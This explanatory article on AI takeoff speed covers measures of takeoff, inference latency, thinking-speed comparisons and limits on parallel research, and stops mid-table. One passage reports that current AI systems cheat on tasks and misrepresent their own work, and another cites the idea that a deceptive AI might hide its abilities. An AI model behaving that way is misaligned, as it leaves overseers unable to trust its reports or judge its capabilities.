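# AI takeoff speed and whether faster computation can produce rapid capability gains

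## What an AI takeoff is and how its speed is measured

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching skilled people to far surpassing them. Researchers have argued for nearly two decades about how long it would last, and their estimates range from hours to decades. A shorter takeoff would give governments, companies and safety researchers less time to notice the change and respond.

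One argument for a short takeoff starts from the speed of computers. Suppose an AI system could do a good researcher's job and worked 100 times faster than a person. In a year it would do a century's worth of thinking, though that might not produce a century's worth of progress.

Faster computation does not automatically produce rapid capability gains, because subjective time and wall-clock time are different. Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock shows. Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience a system gets through, expressed as the time a person would need for it. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster has a hundred subjective years in each wall-clock year, but a chemical reaction or a chip factory goes no faster than before. If a project needs a hundred hours of thinking and a hundred hours of waiting for an experiment, speeding up the thinking a hundredfold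 cuts the total from 200 hours to 101, so the project finishes about twice as fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known advocate of a very short takeoff, considered minds running a million times as fast as people in a 2013 passage that appears in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and get through the 24 centuries between Socrates and Turing in less than a day. Chipmakers had been taking about a year and a half to produce each new generation of computing hardware. Minds that fast would presumably need less time, but dividing by a million gives 47 seconds, which is no better as a forecast because other inputs would then limit progress. Most of the dispute is about where between those two figures the answer lies.

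Computation is one of those other inputs, and AI developers divide it among three uses that compete for the same chips. Training compute is used to create a model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, including when the model does AI research. Experimental compute is used to test ideas before a full training run. Developers can get more out of all three by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5-fold per year.

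### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each machine must build a successor that is better than it is at building machines.

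In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors adding many technologies over decades. But he also thought growth could eventually become much faster. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes an article he wrote that year in which the world economy's doubling time falls from about 15 years to between a week and a month. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later made the case for a gradual takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anybody builds the transformative AI itself. Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff built around compute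 in 2023, and economists have since been expressing these ideas as equations whose parameters they can try to estimate.

### Three ways to time a takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between a machine reaching general human-level intelligence and one becoming radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. During the takeoff, the system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about this, partly because the chapter does not quantify how far away the crossover is.

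None of the classes covers a takeoff of three weeks, even though "years of progress in weeks" is the conclusion of the argument from computing speed. A bigger difficulty is deciding when a takeoff begins. In December 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks of a few seconds. They sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. They also cheat on tasks, misrepresent their own work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Such systems are above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so Bostrom's measure has no obvious starting point.

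Christiano's test avoids the problem by measuring the economy rather than the machines. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Christiano expects the same order at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The test detects a warning phase, a period when economic growth is clearly abnormal but not yet at its most extreme.

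"Slow" is a misleading word for this scenario. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, more than six times the present rate. History offers some support for the slow scenario. The research project AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

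More recent work measures takeoff by how many years of progress AI compresses into a shorter period. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that automating AI research compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. Their estimates for compressing the same amounts into four months are roughly 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means what compute and software together have recently delivered in a year, though in this scenario software has to deliver it alone.

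These odds start from the point at which an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 researchers' worth of thinking for each one replaced, so the starting point already includes a large increase in speed. The size of a "year of progress" also depends on which year is taken as the standard. If progress was faster in 2026 than in 2024, "three years of progress" is a larger amount to someone who uses 2026 as the standard.

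The same takeoff can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Suppose people produce 100 units of output every year, while AI systems produce 0.02 units in the first year, 0.2 in the second, then 2, 20 and 200. Suppose also that AI research continues at its recent pace, and that AI matches skilled people at the start of the third year and far surpasses them two years later.

| Measure | What it registers in this example | Verdict |
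|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes | Two years from human level to far beyond it | Moderate |
| Christiano's test | Output goes 100, 100.2, 102, 120, 300: a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | Fast |
| Compressed years | One year of AI progress per calendar year | No explosion at all |

In the example, AI output grows tenfold every year throughout, but the world economy's total growth speeds up only once AI output is no longer a tiny part of it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this as an objection to Christiano's test. In a reply beneath the post, a commenter who is evidently Christiano calculates that if AI labour simply adds to human labour, the test's result depends on whether AI output grows more or less than threefold a year. The commenter had raised the odds of a fast takeoff, on this definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of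 that probability now in cases close to the threshold. The commenter also lists reasons why real growth would be slower than simple addition implies, chiefly that people and AI systems need each other's work and that computers take time to build, but still expects the result to depend on how one values AI research relative to other kinds of thinking.

AI could also advance quickly while output barely grows. Yudkowsky objects to the test because regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years without slowing laboratory research, and because a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise calls world output an overrated measure. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming deception or regulation. In one of their models, AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skill of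 improving algorithms, while the broader skills that the economy pays for lag behind. Output is a reasonable measure of how much AI has changed ordinary life, but it could start to rise long after AI research has sped up.

### Fast, accelerating and sudden

People who say that takeoff will be fast may mean that progress will be quick, that it will speed up, or that it will come in a jump. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

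Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year is improving fast but not accelerating, because its growth rate stays the same. There is some evidence of acceleration in AI progress. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Chan and colleagues nonetheless describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Both descriptions are defensible because they use different measures of progress.

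In a jump, by contrast, one system would be far more capable than its predecessor, with no intermediate versions. Jumps are hard to distinguish from steady growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper about a benchmark in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable, even though the growth rate is the same.

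A continuous takeoff can still be fast. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI progresses without jumps, yet it goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away.

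### Automating research and sustaining acceleration

Good uses "unquestionably" to link two claims, that AI could do all the work of AI research and that progress would then keep speeding up. The first could be true without the second. Cunningham and colleagues call the second self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps getting faster even though human labour and compute do not grow.

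Fully automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million automated ones, its progress would speed up sharply. But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If that difficulty rose faster than each new system's ability to cope with it, progress would slow again after this one large speed-up. Shortages of compute or data could have the same effect.

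Progress can also accelerate before AI development is fully automated. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development work and the gains compound, even though people still choose the research directions and judge the results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for acceleration at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability raises future research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

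People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, and researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, have sorted the usages. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Ord's definition is the broadest, and includes cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that definition recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, since researchers were already using AI to find better training algorithms in 2016, but by Anthropic's it had not happened by June 2026.

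"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress in months. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but Ord suspects that nobody in the field expects to see it in reality. Self-sustaining acceleration is a more useful idea for judging the argument from speed, because data could show whether it is happening. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. It would not be sufficient, since growth also accelerates when its rate rises only slightly each year. In a rough calibration published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

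## How fast AI systems can run compared with people

Comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses, the connections between brain cells, is a poor guide to how fast an AI system thinks, because a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick of its clock. This comparison is the best-known reason to expect machine minds that think millions of times faster than people. Synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, at least ten million times as often.

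*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed for AI work, to show that basic operations take many clock ticks. Fetching data from the chip's closest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next closest takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's work, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

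A language model has to do many of these multiplications in sequence. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it needs each token before it can work out the next. Every token requires a pass through all the model's layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The post's example is a model with about 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock ticks, so the model can write 50 tokens a second.

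That figure of 50 is out of date, and it was never a physical limit. A multiplication takes 100 microseconds if each GPU is to work near its full capacity. An operator who accepts some idle capacity can finish it sooner by splitting it among many GPUs. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) estimates 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication on a large cluster of A100s. At that speed, a model with 160 multiplications in sequence would take about 0.7 milliseconds per token, which is roughly 1,400 tokens a second.

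### What sets the time for one token

Splitting the work has a cost, because the GPUs must exchange their partial results before the next step can begin. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, captures this in a simple formula:

time per token = 2Lmh(√N − 1) + W/(NB)

The first term is the time GPUs spend waiting for each other's messages. L is the number of layers, m the number of exchanges per layer, h the time a message takes to hop from one GPU to the next, and N the number of GPUs. The second term is the time they spend reading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. W is the size of the weights and B is how fast each GPU can read. The formula leaves out the time for arithmetic because GPUs can do it while they read, and at moderate loads it takes no longer than the reading.

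An example model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, 80 layers and four exchanges per layer. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads 3.3 terabytes a second, and Erdil puts the time for one hop at one microsecond.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Waiting for messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignoring its memory limit) | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
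| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding GPUs beyond 26 makes the model slower. Better chips help only modestly. Erdil's fuller model, which includes the time it takes to start each computation and each exchange, gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second for a compressed version of a similar model on H100s. The maximum is 105 on V100s, which are two generations older. The shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a model's size. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

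Building a much larger chip is one way to reduce both terms. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, with more on-chip memory than any other AI processor, so data travel a shorter distance.

### Measured speeds

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens a second, according to Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023). The strongest models of 2026 are several times faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 69 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its fastest setting. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78.1 for DeepSeek's flagship. Newer models are not always faster. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 54 tokens a second for Astra, the newer and more capable model, and 68 for Sol.

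Lighter models run much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a table of Artificial Analysis results from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358 and Inception's Mercury 2 at 1,075. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for a coding model on Cerebras chips, which InfoQ (2026) puts at about 15 times the speed of earlier versions. But Codex-Spark is smaller than the standard GPT-5.3-Codex, so the chips don't account for all of the speedup. OpenAI also notes that GPUs still produce tokens more cheaply for general use.

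### Trading throughput for speed

These speeds are for a single user. Operators also care about throughput, the total number of tokens a chip produces per second for all its users, and they can raise it by batching, which means processing many requests together. In an example from Steinhardt's 2022 post, an A100 running one input through a small stack of matrices takes 330 microseconds to read the weights and only 1.6 microseconds to do the calculation. If it processes 256 inputs together, it can reuse the same weights, and the whole batch takes about 400 microseconds. Each user waits about a fifth longer, but the chip does more than 200 times as much work per second.

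An operator can also give up throughput for speed. Steinhardt estimated that cutting throughput by a factor of k makes a model k² times faster. Each GPU handles a square block of a weight matrix for a batch of inputs. If the batch and each side of the block are made k times smaller, each GPU has k³ times less arithmetic to do. It also becomes k times less efficient, because it moves more data for each calculation, so it finishes k² times sooner. An operator could therefore trade k³ parallel copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. The 2023 forecast applies this to a model that thinks five times as fast as a person. With k = 5, the model would think 125 times as fast as a person, while throughput would fall fivefold.

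The rule leaves out the fixed delays in each step, as Steinhardt acknowledged. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* explains that operators could keep quadrupling speed for every doubling of cost if there were no such delays. The delays make the gains run out quickly. For several models on H100s, Erdil calculated both a commercially sensible speed and the highest speed possible at any price. These are 61 and 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, and 116 and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. An operator already running at the commercially sensible speed could therefore go only about twice as fast, whereas the rule with k = 5 predicts a twenty-five-fold gain. An operator who started from a slower and cheaper service could gain more.

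Commercial prices provide a rougher check on the rule. Anthropic advertises a fast mode for *Claude Fable 5.2* that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, whereas the rule predicts that halving throughput makes a model four times as fast. But if the price includes a premium for speed, throughput may have fallen by a factor of only 1.6, which would fit the rule. The rule is plausible for small changes but badly wrong for large ones on GPUs.

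Speculative decoding partly avoids the problem by producing several tokens per pass. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability and the draft is five tokens long, Erdil's formula gives an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. The net gain is smaller because drafting takes time. Speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. Lengthening the draft soon adds little, since at 80% acceptance even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per pass.

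The minimum time for a given design is the number of steps that must happen in order, multiplied by the shortest time each can take, but engineers can change the design. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a 70-billion-weight Llama model that writes 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware and completes a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Its suggestions include merging layers, compressing the model's reasoning, building the weights permanently into a chip and inventing a terser programming language. By the paper's guess, all of them together might cut the time to 10 milliseconds. Nobody has built such a system, and several of the suggestions would replace the model with a simpler one, which may not do the work as well.

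In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips defends the million-fold figure by proposing a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Another commenter objects that signals would take time to cross such a large machine and that the model's layers would still have to run in sequence. The engineer replies that the circuits could be spread over about 10,000 chips connected by optical links, but doubts that anyone would build the machine, because running many slower copies of the model on the same silicon would earn far more.

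### From tokens to human thinking speed

Nobody knows how many tokens a person thinks per second. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast uses a study that found people think at about 380 words a minute. At four tokens to every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second. By this measure, GPT-4 ran at almost exactly human speed in April 2023. Steinhardt's central forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. Models that generate 50 to 70 tokens a second are already six to eight times as fast as a person.

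Other measures give very different results. The same study found that those flashes of thought, if expanded into full sentences, would amount to about 4,200 words a minute. The table compares a typical leading model of 2026 with a model running on chips built for speed.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 60 tokens/s | Model at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 60 | 45 times as fast | 750 times |
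| Speaking | 160 | 17 times | 280 times |
| Reading | 300 | 9 times | 150 times |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 7 times | 120 times |
| Thinking, in full sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 times | 11 times |

The number of tokens per word matters less. Steinhardt suspects that two tokens per word may be more realistic, which would lower every multiple by a third. It is harder to say how much thought each word represents. Models are wordy, so each of their words may represent less thought than a person's. But some of what they write is code or carefully sourced argument, which people produce far more slowly than they think in words.

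The comparison depends on the unit, and counting calculations instead of words reverses the result. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. DeepSeek's flagship uses 49 billion weights per token and about two calculations per weight, so at 78 tokens a second it does less than 1% as many calculations as the brain. Nobody knows how many of the brain's calculations a given thought needs, so this does not show that the model thinks a hundred times more slowly than a person.

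AI systems can also work more hours than people. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A system that works seven times as fast as a person and never stops could therefore do about 30 years of full-time work in one year, provided that its work is as good and it never has to wait.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast of a software intelligence explosion starts from AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people, which is about 250 tokens a second by the 380-word yardstick. Lighter models already write that quickly, but the strongest do not. A mind a million times as fast as a person would need more than 8 million tokens a second. If each token still took 200 multiplications in sequence, each multiplication would have to finish in 0.6 nanoseconds, which is less than one clock cycle on an A100.

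### Thinking time and task time

A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to finish a job. OpenAI estimates the duration of a coding task by adding the time the model takes to write its output, the time it takes to process its input, the time its tools take to run, and network delays. Suppose a task needs 30,000 tokens of output and five minutes of software tests. At 60 tokens a second, the writing takes 500 seconds and the whole task takes 800. At 1,000 tokens a second, the writing takes 30 seconds and the whole task takes 330. Writing almost 17 times as fast makes the whole task only 2.4 times as fast. OpenAI ran into this problem with Codex-Spark and had to shorten the delays around the model, which it did by cutting the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80%.

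Models also take longer to finish a task when they reason more. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, first for intelligence. It took an average of 41.5 minutes per task, counting only the time spent producing tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the model would produce about 150,000 tokens in that time, equivalent to about five hours of human thought at 380 words a minute. The fastest model per task in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a light version of GPT-6 on a low setting, took 0.6 minutes.

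A model can also finish a task sooner while writing more slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%, even though Sol writes about a quarter more tokens per second. Astra most likely finished sooner because it needs fewer tokens and steps to reach the same point.

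## What a research effort gains from faster minds and from more of them

A developer with enough chips can make an AI system think faster, up to a point, or run more copies of it. Both increase the amount of thinking done in a day. But some thinking can't begin until earlier thinking has finished, and extra copies do little to speed it up. Much of the dispute about takeoff speed is over how much of research has to be done in sequence like this.

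### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Good's argument is about machines that design more intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster machines. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years.

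Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, since a machine could become faster without becoming more intelligent. But the two would work well together. In Chalmers's example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The laws of physics would eventually stop the series, though Chalmers thinks human minds are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

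The speed argument's premise about hardware has become less plausible. Even Yudkowsky, who popularised a short version of the argument as a teenager, does not rest the case for a very short takeoff on ever-faster chips. By 2013, when he wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, new chip factories had barely raised the speed of sequential computation for nine years. He had come to doubt that faster hardware would be a key factor in an intelligence explosion, and expected AI systems to gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing chips.

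The same work nonetheless explains why fast thinking would be valuable. Yudkowsky defines time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, presumably because its most valuable discoveries depend on earlier ones. Computers have enormous serial depth. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion statements in sequence. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion operations in sequence in a day, although each would be far simpler than a statement.

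How much faster thinking helps research depends on the field. In theoretical mathematics, the speed of thought is almost the only limit on progress. Yudkowsky suspects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated by the shortage of telescope time.

### Hutter's inside and outside views

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If its computers get faster, and the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, nobody inside can tell, because everything takes as much subjective time as before. Only inhabitants who can see out notice a change, which is that the physical world seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up. For a while they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind and may eventually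 be unable to tell the society's activity from noise.

Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. For example, noughts and crosses has a best strategy, and a player who already follows it cannot improve by thinking faster. Similarly, people are more intelligent than dogs for reasons other than speed of thought.

This is a good reason to keep the two ideas apart, but it does little to show that a takeoff would be slow. If the simulated society made a century of ordinary progress in one year, its neighbours would have to cope with a century of new technology in that year, even if the pace felt normal to the inhabitants. AI developers also differ from Hutter's society, because they can speed up the researcher but not the researcher's whole world. Hutter considers this case too. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not gets less new information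 per thought, but has more time to reflect on what it already has. Its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with the same observations.

Hutter acknowledges that the line between speed and intelligence is not always clear. Many algorithms produce better answers with more computation. A chess program that can examine more positions before its clock runs out will usually play better moves, and its opponent cannot tell whether it is cleverer or just faster.

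### One fast mind or a hundred copies

Suppose a research project has ten steps. Each step takes a person ten days of thought, followed by a one-day experiment, and no step can start until the previous experiment has finished.

| Who does the project | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 days | 10 days | 110 days |
| One mind at 100 times human speed | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |
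| 100 copies at human speed, if they cannot share the thinking within a step | 100 days | 10 days | 110 days |
| 100 copies, if they can share half of it | 50.5 days | 10 days | 60.5 days |
| 100 copies, if they can share all of it | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |

A fast mind can do the work of many slow copies by switching between their tasks, but the copies can match the fast mind only if they can divide the thinking perfectly. The copies have no advantage even when there is plenty of separate work to do. With a hundred such projects, the copies could take one each and finish in 110 days. The fast mind could finish all of them in about 101 days by working on other projects while it waited for each experiment.

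By Steinhardt's rule of thumb, running a model at 100 times its usual speed would mean giving up 1,000 copies at the usual speed, and fixed delays on present GPUs make such a speed-up impossible. Developers who buy more chips will therefore get most of their extra thinking from more copies.

Neither option shortens the ten days of experiments. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how much a program can gain from parallel processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast, the speedup for the whole is:

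1/((1 − f) + f/S)

If a project needs 100 hours of work and AI can do 90 of those hours' work 1,000 times as fast, then f = 0.9 and S = 1,000. The 90 hours shrink to about five minutes, the other ten are unchanged, and the project goes about 9.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 10 times, whereas halving the ten hours that AI could not speed up would raise it to almost 20. In Duraisamy's own, less favourable example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, and the whole project goes about 1.65 times as fast.

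Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers who could do much more thinking would probably change that mix. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law (1988) as a counterpoint, in which people with a bigger computer take on a bigger problem in the same time. Researchers could likewise put more thought into each experiment, and perhaps need fewer of them. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that human thinking is the current bottleneck. If instruments became the bottleneck instead, people would invest in making them faster. But building a new instrument takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so the remaining delay could still be long by the standards of a fast takeoff.

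The economist Benjamin Jones allows for such differences in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. His model includes the share of research tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them, which correspond roughly to f and S, as well as the strength of the bottlenecks. In this model, AI could speed up software design much more than cancer research even if it did the same share of the tasks in both.

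### A workforce of 20 million

If developers will mostly be adding copies, the number they could run matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they take as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

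The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that no inference compute would go to customers.

The amount of thinking depends on how fast the copies of a model run as well as how many there are. A model that writes 60 tokens a second around the clock produces about 5 million tokens a day, or ten researcher-days of thinking. Roughly 2 million copies at that speed would therefore do the work of 20 million people.

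Human experience suggests that adding people to a problem helps less than one might hope. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky, who cites the game, later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes it weaker evidence. Yudkowsky also has the impression that science has the same problem. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits to knowing the fields involved mostly from a distance.

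The implications for AI depend on the reason. If discoveries have become harder to make, or if each has to wait for the one before, millions of AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty. If the cause is human institutions, AI systems might avoid it. Yudkowsky leans towards the institutional explanation. People take decades to train, can exchange ideas only through speech and writing, and sometimes cling to a theory until they retire. A developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned.

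Copies of an AI system would still have to spend effort on coordination. By Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, a team's communication burden grows with the square of its size, because the number of possible pairs does. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. AI systems may cope with this better than people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes training makes to their weights.

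It is less clear whether a group of copies would be more intelligent than a single copy. Hutter thought that adding inhabitants to the simulated society would leave each individual as limited as before, though the society might invent things faster. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but nobody knows how far this effect extends. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of fast, human-level systems would together count as superintelligent. But they think human groups succeed partly because their members differ, and they leave open how much near-identical models could gain from working together.

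### The limits of parallel research

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard models of an intelligence explosion leave out this problem. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) begins by distinguishing making goods from making discoveries. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least do everything twice and sell twice as much. A research team that does everything twice has two copies of the same ideas, and the second copy is almost worthless.

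Standard models allow for some duplicated work. In them, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by a fixed proportion, which depends on the parameter λ, no matter how large the effort already is. If that proportion is 50%, going from 1,000 researchers to 20 million, which takes a little over 14 doublings, would make progress about 330 times as fast.

Trammell finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. A factory that makes robots could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers worked on it with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI researchers could not avoid such rounds by testing every possibility at once, even with a vast supply of chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with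 present technology would take a device so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up work, doing the parts simultaneously and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would be one such tool, because engineers could test many changes in it at once. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is another. In Trammell's model, the scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits effective research effort. If existing tools could coordinate only 100,000 of the 20 million researchers in the example above, progress would be about 15 times as fast instead of 330. The other 19.9 million researchers would add nothing until the tools improved.

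The outcome of automating research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard models hold, and progress can explode |
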